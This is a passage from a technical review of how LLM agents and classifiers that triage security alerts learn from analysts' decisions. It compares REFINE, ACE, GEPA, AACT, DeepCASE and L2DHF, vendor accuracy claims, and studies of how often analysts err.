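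Chen and colleagues published one run step by step, using alerts about programs accessing LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. The learning set had 8 threats and 92 harmless alerts. With the initial skill, the agent caught all eight threats but also escalated 44 harmless alerts. The first revision let it dismiss alerts about programs that met four conditions for being trusted. Accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but the agent now missed two threats. Two further revisions of that skill were right on all five alerts in their batches but on only about a fifth of the full set. Because of the limit on parents, the search then returned to the initial skill. That branch produced a skill with 94% accuracy that missed one threat, an uncommon program with a valid signature but incomplete identity details. A last revision caught that threat but lowered accuracy to 91%, and the global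 gate chose it over the skill with 94% accuracy.

The run also shows how little the batch gate can check. If a parent skill misses no threats, its batch may consist entirely of false alarms. This may be how the first revision passed the gate despite missing two of the eight threats. The score used in choosing parents doesn't compensate, because closing a harmless alert instead of escalating it adds three points, while catching a threat instead of missing it adds only two. Only the global gate ensures that the final skill has perfect recall on the learning set.

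Chen and colleagues argue that a penalty for missed threats could not replace the gates, because one edit to the text can drop recall straight from 1.0 to 0.75. This doesn't quite hold for the final choice, where a penalty per miss larger than the whole possible range of accuracy would select the same skill as the global gate. The argument is stronger for the search, where so large a penalty could discard skills that are one rule away from being acceptable.

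### What happened on later alerts

Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four types of alerts from a large company's SOC: phishing emails, suspicious programs running on computers (Host-Process), access to login credentials (NTLM-Hash), and signs that malware was contacting its operator (PROC2_HEYE). They compared it with two other methods, GEPA and ACE, and with the agent with no skill. For each alert type, the three methods learned from 100 alerts and triaged 150 from a later period. All three had the same budget and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the researchers ran each method three times. The reference labels were the analysts' dispositions, so recall here means the share of alerts escalated by analysts that the agent also escalated.

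The table shows averages, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy, recall and class counts. On the later phishing alerts, for example, REFINE was right on 63% of 150 alerts, or 94.5 on average. Subtracting the 66 correctly identified threats leaves 28.5 correct dismissals out of 84 harmless alerts, or 34%.

| Alert type (later threats / harmless) | Method | Accuracy, learning set | Recall, learning set | Accuracy, later alerts | Recall, later alerts | Harmless later alerts closed |
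|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (66 / 84) | No skill | 0.550 | 0.987 | 0.490 | 0.977 | 11% |
| | GEPA | 0.767 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.847 | 63% |
| | ACE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.717 | 0.843 | 62% |
| | REFINE | 0.780 | 1.000 | 0.630 | 1.000 | 34% |
| Host-Process (60 / 90) | No skill | 0.660 | 0.813 | 0.720 | 0.773 | 68% |
| | GEPA | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.730 | 0.490 | 89% |
| | ACE | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.580 | 87% |
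| | REFINE | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.807 | 76% |
| NTLM-Hash (19 / 131) | No skill | 0.217 | 0.920 | 0.547 | 0.827 | 51% |
| | GEPA | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.873 | 0.490 | 93% |
| | ACE | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.817 | 0.917 | 80% |
| | REFINE | 0.907 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 1.000 | 47% |
| PROC2_HEYE (5 / 145) | No skill | 0.917 | 0.890 | 0.887 | 1.000 | 88% |
| | GEPA | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.933 | 99% |
| | ACE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 99% |
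| | REFINE | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 98% |

The Host-Process results are the most worrying. Without feedback, the agent missed about 14 of the 60 later threats. After learning from analysts' decisions, it missed about 25 with ACE and 31 with GEPA. Its accuracy still rose slightly with both methods because it closed more harmless alerts, so a SOC that tracked only the agent's agreement rate would have recorded an improvement. Recall was lower than the untrained agent's on all four alert types with GEPA and on two with ACE.

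REFINE missed about 12 of the 60, far fewer than GEPA or ACE but only about two fewer than the agent with no skill. With three runs on one set of alerts, that two-miss difference could easily be chance. REFINE did better than GEPA and ACE on this alert type mostly because those two methods made the agent worse.

Rewriting instructions can make an agent more or less willing to escalate without making it better at telling attacks from harmless activity. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports this result for nine prompts given to a classifier of cyber misuse. The prompts traded false positives for false negatives, and none beat the original on both. REFINE, by contrast, caught more threats and closed more harmless alerts than the untrained agent on two of its four alert types, Phishing and Host-Process. On PROC2_HEYE, it closed more harmless alerts at the same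 recall. On NTLM-Hash, it caught all 19 threats where the untrained agent caught about 16, but it closed slightly fewer harmless alerts. ACE beat the untrained agent on both measures on NTLM-Hash, and a SOC willing to miss one or two threats in 19 might prefer its 80% closure rate to REFINE's 47%.

Skills with perfect recall on the learning set can have lower recall on later alerts. Chen and colleagues applied REFINE's global gate to ACE's candidates to check whether ACE had found a suitable skill but failed to select it. No phishing candidates passed. The selected Host-Process candidates had recall of 1.0 on the learning set but 0.575 on later alerts. Recall for REFINE's own Host-Process skills fell from 1.0 to 0.807.

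One reason for such drops is that a search picks the luckiest candidate as well as the best. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the effect. If k candidates are really no better than the original, and the search tests each on the same n examples, the best one will appear to gain about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

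where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference in score between a candidate and the original. In one of their GEPA runs, with 100 examples, nine candidates and a σ of 0.181, the expected gain from luck was 3.8 points. The search reported a gain of 1.3 points, and the chosen prompt then scored 0.8 points below the original on new examples. In another run, a SkillOpt edit raised the score on the selection set from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered it by 3.2 points on new examples. The formula treats the candidates as independent, which revisions of one another are not, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

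REFINE's search was similar in size, with 100 alerts and eight skills in the published run. It used the same 100 alerts to draft the skill, revise it and choose the final version, whereas GEPA is designed to use separate examples for revision and selection. A third set of alerts, used only for the final choice, would show earlier if a skill fits past alerts too closely, but only if the set contained enough attacks.

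Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of REFINE mattered by removing them, using the Host-Process learning set. Without the initial skill, average recall fell to 0.933, and none of the three runs produced a skill with perfect recall. Removing the priority for missed threats and false alarms had the same effect. With both removed, recall was 0.817. The researchers removed the repeated reflection and the recall gates only together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Recall was then 0.975, and one of the three runs reached perfect recall. Four of the five reduced versions had higher accuracy than the full system. These results come from the alerts used for learning, so they show which parts help the search satisfy its constraint, but not which parts help the agent catch later attacks. REFINE again reached perfect recall on all four learning sets in a repeat with another model,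 Kimi-K2.6, but that result has the same limit.

### What wrong dispositions do to the constraint

The recall constraint covers only the alerts that analysts escalated. Suppose ten alerts in a learning set are attacks and analysts dismissed two of them. A skill can dismiss the same two and still have a measured recall of 100%, though its true recall is 80%. The search favours this outcome because, if the agent correctly escalates one of the two, REFINE counts it as a false alarm, gives it second priority for reflection and prompts an LLM to revise the skill so that the agent closes such alerts.

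The opposite mistake, escalating a harmless alert, can instead limit how many harmless alerts the agent can close. Suppose a learning set has 92 harmless alerts, 30 of them from the same backup program, and an analyst escalated one of the 30 out of caution. The constraint then requires the agent to escalate that alert. If nothing in the data distinguishes it from the other 29, the agent must escalate all 30 and can close at most 62 of the 92 harmless alerts, or 67%. Even if analysts wrongly escalate only 1% of harmless alerts, with each mistake independent of the others, the chance of at least one among 92 is 1 − 0.99⁹², or about 60%.

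The reflecting LLM will probably find something that distinguishes the alert, whether or not it is relevant. REFINE's reflection prompt states that similar alerts with different dispositions often differ in some other respect, and it instructs the LLM to find that difference and turn it into a rule. This is useful when the analysts had a real reason that they did not write down, but the LLM may also produce a rule when one of them made a mistake. For example, if the escalated backup alert happened to occur at night, the LLM might add a rule about backups at night to the skill. The prompt follows from Chen and colleagues' choice to treat inconsistent dispositions as differences in standards, not as noise.

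Relaxing the constraint would help with some errors but create a new risk. With 40 escalated alerts, a required recall of 0.95 would let the search miss two of them. These would tend to be the two that lower accuracy the most when they are kept. They might be an analyst's mistakes, but they might equally be the attacks that look most like normal activity.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) studies classifiers that keep the more serious kind of error below a set level. A classifier trained without correcting for errors in its labels still keeps the serious error below that level with high probability, but it becomes too cautious. For triage, that would mean catching attacks while closing too few harmless alerts, as in the backup example. This depends on the attacks that analysts escalated being representative of those they dismissed. If analysts regularly dismiss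 one kind of attack, high recall on the kinds they recognise is no evidence that the agent will catch it. REFINE also searches through rewritten texts and has no comparable guarantee.

Experiments on wrong feedback are scarce. Zhang and colleagues made ACE's reflecting role give harmful advice while it learned the financial labelling task. With harmful advice at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the 70.7% of the unadapted model. With harmful advice at one step in five, it was 76.1%, only about two points below the result with no harmful advice. ACE's accuracy thus dropped only slightly when a fair number of lessons were bad but the rest were sound. A rule requiring perfect recall is more sensitive to errors, because a single wrong escalation can restrict every skill the rule accepts. Chen and colleagues report no test with deliberately wrong labels. Reversing a few dispositions in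 a learning set and rerunning the search would be an easy way to measure the effect.

### Outdated dispositions and when to relearn

An analyst's disposition can be right when it is recorded but wrong as guidance a few months later. Chen and colleagues give the example of an internet address or file that analysts once had to escalate as a sign of an attack. After the company blocks it at the edge of its network, the agent can dismiss alerts about it. If REFINE kept the old escalation in its learning set, the recall constraint would force every later skill to keep escalating such alerts. As the set accumulated old cases, a skill would have to satisfy more and more outdated requirements.

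REFINE therefore builds each new learning set from the latest period, drafts a new initial skill and repeats the whole search. Starting over also keeps the skill short. REFINE's final skills had about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens, while ACE's accumulated playbooks had 18,000 to 58,000. An analyst can read and correct a text of a few thousand tokens. But because the published procedure starts from a new draft each time, someone would have to copy over any corrections staff had made to the old skill.

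Starting over can also remove protection against rare attacks. The NTLM-Hash learning set contained only eight threats, even though the researchers had added all the real ones they could find from the same period. If the next period contains no example of a technique, an agent using the new skill can dismiss attacks that use that technique without violating the constraint. A SOC could reduce this risk by keeping a small set of confirmed attacks across rounds and having someone regularly check that each still deserves escalation.

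A new round starts if staff find even one missed attack in a sample of the alerts that the agent closed by itself. It also starts if accuracy on live alerts falls significantly, for instance to more than two standard deviations below its recent average.

The NTLM-Hash results show the kind of change that the accuracy trigger should catch. REFINE closed 90% of harmless alerts in the learning set but only 47% of the later ones. Almost 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the learning set, such as new security software and applications used by new employees. The agent dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs and 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. It erred on the side of caution, so analysts spent more time on harmless alerts, but no known threat got through.

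On Host-Process, the accuracy trigger would not have caught the fall in recall from 1.0 on the learning set to 0.807 on later alerts, because accuracy rose slightly, from 0.763 to 0.777. Only the sampled checks could have revealed the missed threats, and only if the sample included one and the reviewer recognised it. A SOC could add a trigger based on the kinds of alert the agent receives, such as a rising share of alerts from programs absent from the learning set. This trigger would not require any dispositions.

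Chen and colleagues tested one round of learning for each alert type. They found that a skill can go out of date from one period to the next, but they did not measure how well a second round would restore it. A second round would also have fewer human dispositions to learn from, because the agent would already be closing some alerts by itself.

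## Retraining models and choosing which alerts analysts label

As an agent closes more alerts by itself, somebody has to choose which ones analysts still label. This choice matters most when the team retrains a model, which means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the output matches the labels more closely. In the full loop, software selects alerts, analysts label them, a training program updates the weights, and the updated model helps select the next alerts.

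Veeramachaneni and colleagues described an early example, AI², in 2016. It used several outlier-detection methods to score how unusual logged activity was. Each day it showed an analyst a limited number of the highest-scoring events to label as attacks or normal activity. The system then trained a classifier on the labels and used it alongside the outlier scores to choose the next day's events. The researchers reported that, on 3.6 billion log lines, AI² detected about 85% of attacks, roughly three times as many as outlier detection alone, with about a fifth of the false positives.

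Selecting the most unusual events works when attacks look strange. But it also takes up analysts' time with harmless oddities, such as a new backup job, and it can miss an intruder who uses the same tools as the administrators.

### Uncertainty sampling

Active learning means choosing which examples to label, and its best-known rule is uncertainty sampling. Suppose a model gives each alert a probability p of being an attack and escalates those above a threshold τ. Uncertainty sampling sends analysts the alerts with the smallest |p − τ|, because labels on these are most likely to change whether the model escalates similar alerts. If τ is 0.2, a label on an alert scored 0.19 is more useful for training than a label on one scored 0.001, because the analyst will usually agree with the model about the second alert.

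If the model confidently scores a new kind of attack at 0.001, uncertainty sampling will never select it, and the model will go on dismissing it. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) combines alerts near the threshold with some of the highest-scoring ones, and requests labels when the scores of a screener already in use start to shift. When attacks are rare, including high-scoring alerts makes it more likely that the labels cover some attacks. Only a sample of the dismissed alerts can reveal attacks with low scores, and it will find few of them. If an agent dismisses 10,000 alerts a day and one is an attack, a random daily sample of 50 will include an attack about once every 200 days.

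Choosing which alerts analysts label also affects how well a team can measure the model. The model will usually agree with analysts less often on borderline alerts than on the whole queue, and a rise in one agreement rate need not mean a rise in the other. The team therefore needs a separate random sample to measure the model's overall performance.

### Labelling clusters instead of single alerts

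An analyst can label more alerts in the same time by judging them in groups. DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, uses a neural network to analyse each alert together with others from around the same time on the same machine. It then clusters alerts with similar surroundings. An analyst inspects about ten sequences from a cluster and gives the whole cluster one label. A later alert that falls close enough to a labelled cluster automatically receives the same label. If the network's confidence is too low, or the nearest cluster is too far away, DeepCASE assigns no label.

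In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) tested DeepCASE on public data from attacks on eight simulated networks. Each test round had 127,152 alerts, and DeepCASE gave no verdict on an average of 8,558 of them. About three-quarters of those were attacks, so abstaining was sensible. Of these 8,558 alerts, 6,725 formed 99 new clusters. An analyst could label them by inspecting ten sequences per cluster, or 990 in total.

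However, a wrong label applies to every alert in the cluster. If 2% of the alerts in a large cluster are attacks, ten randomly chosen ones will all be harmless about 82% of the time, and the analyst will reasonably label the cluster harmless. Turcotte and colleagues avoided this in their test by giving each cluster the most serious label of any alert in it. A working SOC can't do that, because it would need a label for every alert.

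### How AACT imitates analysts' triage

Turcotte and colleagues built a system called AACT at the security company Sophos, whose analysts monitor many customers' networks. AACT predicts how likely an analyst is to put an alert into an investigation, closes the alerts with a low enough probability, and ranks the rest. The analysts' ordinary decisions serve as labels, so they don't need to label alerts separately.

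Most of AACT's inputs summarise what analysts recently did with similar alerts. For a category of alert c, an action a and a window of 1, 7 or 30 days, the system calculates

share of action a = (alerts in category c that received action a) / (all alerts in category c that analysts resolved)

If analysts resolved 40 unusual-login alerts at one customer in the past 30 days and investigated six, the investigation share is 0.15. AACT calculates this share for each customer, for all customers together, and for each user, machine or other entity named in the alert. If an alert names several entities, AACT uses the highest share among them, because one recently compromised account is enough reason to investigate. A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, calculates a probability from these shares and other inputs, such as how long ago the alert's category last appeared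 at that customer.

Retraining AACT changes its weights and takes about 26 minutes. Between retrainings, its counts of analysts' actions update within five minutes, so a new decision affects the next similar alert almost as quickly as it would in Elastic's lookup of past cases. The updated counts also let AACT treat an internet address as suspicious this week and harmless next month without retraining.

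AACT's treatment of new categories looks risky. When a category is new to a customer, AACT sets its investigation share to zero, the same value it would have if analysts had dismissed every such alert. The model can use other inputs to tell the two cases apart, including the category's share across all customers and the time since it last appeared. Turcotte and colleagues suggest starting each count from a prior estimate, which is sounder.

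Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. To estimate that rate, the system sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category. A false negative was an alert that should have been investigated, so the rate depends on analysts' judgement. An attack that both AACT and the analysts dismissed would not count unless somebody discovered it later.

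Most of the wrongly closed alerts did little harm because the same incidents also produced alerts that AACT kept open. But AACT missed two incidents entirely, and Turcotte and colleagues trace both misses to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Customers report most mislabelled alerts, and analysts correct them before the next retraining, but until then the wrong labels remain in the recent history that AACT uses to score new alerts.

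The sampled alerts also keep human decisions in the training data. Sophos excludes alerts that AACT closed, so that the model does not learn from its own output. In one six-month dataset, this removed 728,834 of 1.2 million alerts. Analysts had investigated about a third of the remaining 474,034, so the training alerts were far more suspicious than those the model received in service.

Turcotte and colleagues also compared AACT with a simpler rule, a comparison missing from Elastic's account. The rule scored each alert only by how often its category had been malicious. On the public attack data, it caught 87.6% of attack alerts and AACT caught 91.0%, while both closed the same share of the queue. DeepCASE caught 67.0%, or 93.2% if alerts without a verdict don't count as misses. Counting past labels by category thus accounted for most of AACT's performance on this dataset. AACT outperformed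 a similar rule on Sophos's own alerts, which are more varied.

### Deciding when to hand an alert to a person

AACT uses a fixed threshold to decide which alerts to close. Learning to defer instead trains a system to decide when a person should take over, taking into account that the person's time costs something and that the person can also be wrong. For each alert, either the agent decides or it hands the alert to an analyst. The aim is to minimise the total of

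- the cost of the agent's errors, on alerts that the agent decides, and
- the cost of review plus the cost of the analyst's errors, on alerts that it hands over.

The agent should therefore hand over an alert when

expected cost of agent error > cost of review + expected cost of analyst error

For example, suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a team counts a missed attack as a loss of 10,000 minutes of work. An agent is about to dismiss an alert that has a 0.5% chance of being an attack, so the expected loss from dismissing it is 50 minutes. If analysts miss 10% of such attacks, the expected loss from handing the alert over is 15 + 5 = 20 minutes, so the agent should hand it over. If analysts miss 80% of them, the expected loss is 15 + 40 = 55 minutes, and the review isn't worth it. An agent that considers only its own uncertainty would treat both cases alike. The example leaves out analysts'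 needless escalations, which would add to the expected loss from review.

To use the formula, someone has to estimate the cost of a missed attack. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies the approach to fraud alerts, with explicit error costs and a limit on how many cases reviewers can handle. Analysts in a SOC also have limited time, so an alert that is worth reviewing according to the formula can still go unreviewed.

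*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes L2DHF, a system that adjusts which alerts it defers to analysts as feedback arrives. A group of classifiers first grades each alert as critical, high, medium, low or normal. If an analyst has already graded an identical alert, the stored grade replaces the classifiers' grade. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to accept the classifiers' grade or ask an analyst. This model learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions and comes to favour those that earn higher rewards.

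The reward depends on whether the analyst changes the grade. Handing over a misgraded alert earns 9 points if it is really critical, 7 if high, 5 if medium, 3 if low and 1 if normal. Handing over a correctly graded alert loses 5 points, and accepting the classifiers' grade earns nothing. On these numbers alone, handing over a really critical alert has a positive expected reward only if 9p > 5(1 − p), where p is the chance that its grade is wrong, so p must be above about 36%. The reward for catching a misgraded critical alert is less than twice the penalty for a needless review, which seems far too low for an alert that could be an intrusion. Jalalvand and colleagues note that a SOC can change the values, which they did not tune.

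They tested L2DHF on two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, simulating 12 weeks with an average of 400 alerts an hour. A single simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, and each review took between one minute for a normal alert and 4.5 minutes for a critical one. On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers graded 84.1% of critical alerts correctly, and L2DHF raised this to 97.7%. A simpler system, which deferred to the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed, reached 86.4%. L2DHF also sent the analyst fewer alerts as it learned, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 an hour in the last 500.

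On CICIDS2017, Jalalvand and colleagues report 100% accuracy on critical alerts, but this covers only the 63% that the deferral model processed before the analyst's time ran out. The other 37% kept the classifiers' grades, which were right 62.4% of the time. Accuracy across all critical alerts was therefore about 86%, still a large gain over the classifiers alone. The number of alerts handed over did not fall on this dataset.

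Ndichu and colleagues object in their survey that L2DHF's feedback was simulated and its baselines undisclosed. The L2DHF paper does describe three baselines: the classifiers alone, a deferral model without the classifiers, and the system with the fixed agreement rule. The objection about feedback is correct and serious. The simulated analyst always gave the dataset's true answer, so every alert that L2DHF handed over was labelled correctly by definition. These alerts made up about a third of those it processed on CICIDS2017.

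Real analysts would sometimes make harmful errors, but L2DHF's reward has no term for them because it treats the analyst's grade as the truth. Its store of past grades would make these errors worse, since a wrong grade would override the classifiers whenever an identical alert returned. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't revise a stored grade, and suggest audits or a second reviewer.

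### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for LLM agents

AACT and L2DHF use small models that read a fixed set of inputs. An LLM agent also chooses which evidence to look for, and developers can train that choice in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the LLM's weights so that it reproduces examples, which can be verdicts alone or whole investigations. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts investigations, and training raises the probability of choices that earned high rewards.

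Verdicts alone would teach an agent little about how to investigate. Wei and colleagues published step-by-step records that are more suitable, and they offer these for training. But they did not train an agent on the records, and they list learning from analyst feedback as future work.

Training on security material does not guarantee good triage either. *CT0* (2026) describes a language model trained for cybersecurity and tests it on 1.59 million alerts from the public collection that Turcotte and colleagues also used. The researchers grouped the alerts and let each method keep about a quarter of the groups. The security model kept only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, and a base model without the security training kept 5.7%. Random selection would have kept about a quarter, and ranking groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4%. The models saw only the name of each alert and a rough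 count, which probably explains much of the failure.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the obvious choice is agreement with analysts' dispositions. But because attacks are rare, an agent that dismisses every alert without investigating will earn almost all of the reward. Developers can penalise missed attacks more heavily, but a reward for the final verdict still doesn't show which searches were useful. Running a full investigation for every attempt also takes a lot of computation.

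Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, avoid both problems by rewarding single steps, and they take the reward from LLMs instead of analysts. For each point in a past investigation, several LLMs propose what to do next. Another model extracts the findings that these proposals would look for, such as an unusual port or a link to a compromised machine. Three LLMs then rank the findings by importance. In a list of K findings, the one ranked k has a weight of (K + 1 − k)², and a candidate step earns

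reward = (sum of weights of the findings it targets) / (sum of all weights)

With five findings, the weights are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. A step that targets only the top finding scores 25/55, or 0.45, while one that targets all of the bottom three scores 14/55, or 0.25. The agent proposes several steps for the same situation, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average.

Zloof and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on data from 2000 and tested it on a dataset from 2018. Both datasets covered distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. The trained agent wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless alerts, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its average F1 was 0.869. Giving all findings equal weight instead of ranking them lowered F1 by 5.9 points. They limit their claims to DDoS alerts and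 did not test how well the larger models that supplied the rankings could triage alerts themselves.

Analysts' mistakes don't affect this reward, but it has other weaknesses. The software never carries out the candidate steps during training, so a step that other LLMs rank highly earns a reward even if it would find nothing. The training also doesn't directly teach the agent when to stop. The judges are not fully consistent. When one LLM ranked the same list repeatedly, its rankings scored 0.692 on a scale where 1 means identical. The method also cannot supply local knowledge. For example, a panel of general models may flag an unusual port as worth checking without any information that a particular company's backup program uses it.

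### What security companies claim

Several companies say they train models on analysts' judgements. CrowdStrike, which sells security software and a monitoring service, claims that every triage, escalation and repair decision by the service's analysts "informs and trains" the models behind its agents. Its analysts also score the decisions of its AI system, Charlotte, during real intrusions. CrowdStrike does not say whether the analysts' decisions change an LLM's weights, a smaller classifier or something else.

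CrowdStrike reports 98% triage accuracy for Charlotte, which a footnote defines as agreement with the company's own analysts. The same team therefore supplies the labels for both training and testing. CrowdStrike's account includes no recall figure, no result for the model without analyst feedback, and no estimate of how often the analysts are wrong. Rapid7 (2025) similarly reports 99.93% accuracy for a triage model that its monitoring service trained and tested. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, a program that dismissed every alert would be more than 99.93% accurate.

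Cohen's *Torq Reflex* describes how Torq, which sells software for automating SOC work, gives each customer a separate classifier and retrains it on that customer's corrections. The classifier gives a verdict and a confidence level. If its confidence is high, its verdict influences the result. Otherwise, an LLM fully analyses the case and the case goes to an analyst, whose decision is used in the next retraining.

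Cohen bases the case for retraining on a review of more than 1,000 corrections. In about half, the AI lacked a fact about the organisation, such as that an administrator was authorised to make a change. Torq recommends supplying such facts as context. In the other half, the AI had the same information as the analyst but reached a different verdict. For example, one team escalated threats even after security software had contained them, while the AI treated them as resolved. Cohen argues that such preferences are hard to write as rules but that a model can learn them from many decisions.

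Torq reports that the classifier matched the corrected verdict on 92% of alerts where an analyst had overruled the AI, compared with 78% for a system that looked up similar past cases. This is the most direct published comparison between retraining a model and giving it past cases as context, but Torq was testing its own product. It doesn't report how many alerts it tested or what share of real attacks the classifier dismissed. The test also excludes alerts that no analyst checked.

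How the data is split could also matter. Torq reports that results stayed within about three points across "folds", or different divisions of the data into training and test sets. It doesn't state whether the test alerts always came later than the training alerts. Turcotte and colleagues warn that random folds give a model information from the future and inflate its score. If analysts overruled the AI ten times about one penetration test, random folds could place nine of those corrections in the training set and the tenth in the test set.

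Cohen also claims that the classifier "can only help", because uncertain alerts return to the usual process. But if the classifier confidently dismisses an attack, its verdict can replace the LLM analysis that might have caught it. Torq says it weights missed threats more heavily by default, which should reduce such mistakes but cannot rule them out.

### How retraining compares with context and instructions

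No published test compares all three ways of using analysts' decisions on the same alerts. Their practical differences are clearer, though they depend partly on the size of the model:

| | Past decisions as context | Rewritten instructions | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little preparation, but longer prompts | A search for each alert type, plus longer prompts | Labels and training, then cheap use if the model is small |
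| Consistency | Varies with the cases retrieved | Same rules each time, though an LLM may apply them differently | Stable between retrainings, if inputs stay the same |
| Auditability | Staff can read the cases | Staff can read the rules | Staff need explanations of the model's output |
| Undoing a bad lesson | Delete the record | Edit the text or restore an old version | Correct the label and retrain |

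Small retrained models are the cheaper choice when there are many alerts. AACT scores about 300 alerts a minute without calling an LLM. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested cost between $0.016 and $0.109 per alert with GPT-4.1. At those prices, the 3.1 million alerts that AACT handled would have cost between about $50,000 and $340,000. However, the agents search for new evidence, while AACT relies on the alert and its history. A team could use a small classifier for routine alerts and an agent for the rest, much as Torq does. Fine-tuning an LLM saves less because the agent still has to run its searches, though its prompts may need fewer instructions.

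Cohen presents consistency as the main advantage of retraining, since an LLM can give different verdicts on the same alert on different days. Torq publishes no measurement of how often this happens, with or without its classifier. A trained classifier will normally give the same answer to the same input, even when that answer is wrong. But its inputs may change, as AACT's do with every analyst decision, and each retraining can also alter verdicts on alerts unrelated to the latest correction.

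When a provider replaces the LLM behind an agent, instructions that suited the old model may work less well with the new one. Owning a classifier's weights protects a team from this because the classifier stays the same, but in Torq's design, alerts it is unsure about still go to the provider's LLM.

An analyst can open the past case that Elastic's agent cites or read the rule in a REFINE skill, but model weights are harder to inspect. AACT partly makes up for this by showing each alert's score and the inputs that affected it most, such as a high share of similar alerts under investigation. That explanation works because each input has a plain meaning. A fine-tuned LLM has no such list of inputs, and the reasons it writes may not reflect what determined its verdict.

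A bad lesson is also hardest to remove when it is stored in a model's weights. The team must work out which label was wrong, and correcting it has no effect until they retrain the model. Training methods that allow for label errors can reduce the harm, but they don't identify every faulty example. AACT retrains in 26 minutes, so it is practical to make a correction within the hour. With a large fine-tuned model, a team may prefer to restore an earlier version, but this also discards every good lesson the model has learned since. In a system like L2DHF, correcting the stored grade would not be enough, because the deferral model would already have learned from the reward that the wrong grade produced.

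## How often analysts are wrong or disagree

Most of the methods described so far treat an analyst's disposition as the right answer. How safe this is depends on how often analysts are wrong. The published evidence on their error rate comes from a few small experiments in which working analysts judged test alerts.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. The researchers picked six cases from alerts the SOC had handled weeks earlier and checked the right answer to each against incident records and the company's equipment database. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no help from colleagues or AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. Three reviewers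 judged whether each explanation showed an understanding of the cause or would be useful to another analyst.

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), got nine wrong and left three blank. They explained 57 of their correct decisions, but only 22 of those explanations (39%) were valid. The paper's results for the individual cases add up to 23 valid explanations, not 22.

| Case | Reference answer | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
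|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to a botnet server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined PowerShell script | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The gap was widest for the developers' traffic, which was harmless because it matched a firewall rule written for developers. Only one of the 11 analysts who made the right decision gave a valid reason. Another wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to a free operating system. At this SOC, such downloads need further scrutiny because they can hide malicious activity. An agent trained on this explanation would learn to dismiss alerts that the SOC wants people to investigate. Checking only the analyst's decision would not reveal the problem,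 because the decision was correct.

This matters for Elastic's agent, whose prompt presents analysts' closure summaries as the truth, and for Microsoft's, which derives lessons from written explanations. Microsoft lets the analyst preview the lesson, but the preview won't help if the analyst believes the wrong reason. A method that learns only from decisions avoids this problem, but it has to infer the reasons.

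Even the valid explanation, which mentioned only a "developer test", would be hard for an agent to use. The reviewer with inside knowledge of the SOC accepted it, while one without it rejected the explanation as too vague. An LLM with no local knowledge is in the second reviewer's position. Moosmann and colleagues suggest that some analysts may have understood the cause and expressed it poorly, but this makes little difference to an agent that receives only the text.

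Experience and confidence were poor guides to who reasoned well in this small group, so trusting the most experienced staff may not solve a SOC's problem. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, and another who rated their own skills low gave several good explanations. The best performers compared several log fields, checked the equipment database and looked for related patterns.

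The 83% figure is an average over cases that the researchers chose to vary in difficulty. A different choice would have produced a different average, so the figure does not estimate accuracy in daily work. The analysts also could not consult colleagues during the test, which 92% said they do when unsure. One reference answer is unclear. The researchers class the Windows connectivity checks as a trivial false alarm, but in a footnote they call the case "a true alarm" because that machine should never have produced such traffic. They may mean only that the rule fired correctly. If they mean that the alert deserved action, nine of the correct decisions become wrong and three of the wrong ones become correct, which lowers the overall figure to 75%.

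### Missed attacks among new analysts

In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) collected many more decisions, from ten newly hired interns who served as tier-1 analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. Working in a copy of the SOC's systems, each intern reviewed 80 of 200 network alerts and decided whether each was worth escalating. Some alerts came from a real customer's network and others from ten recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. A more senior analyst supplied reference answers for 50 of the alerts, including all those from the attacks.

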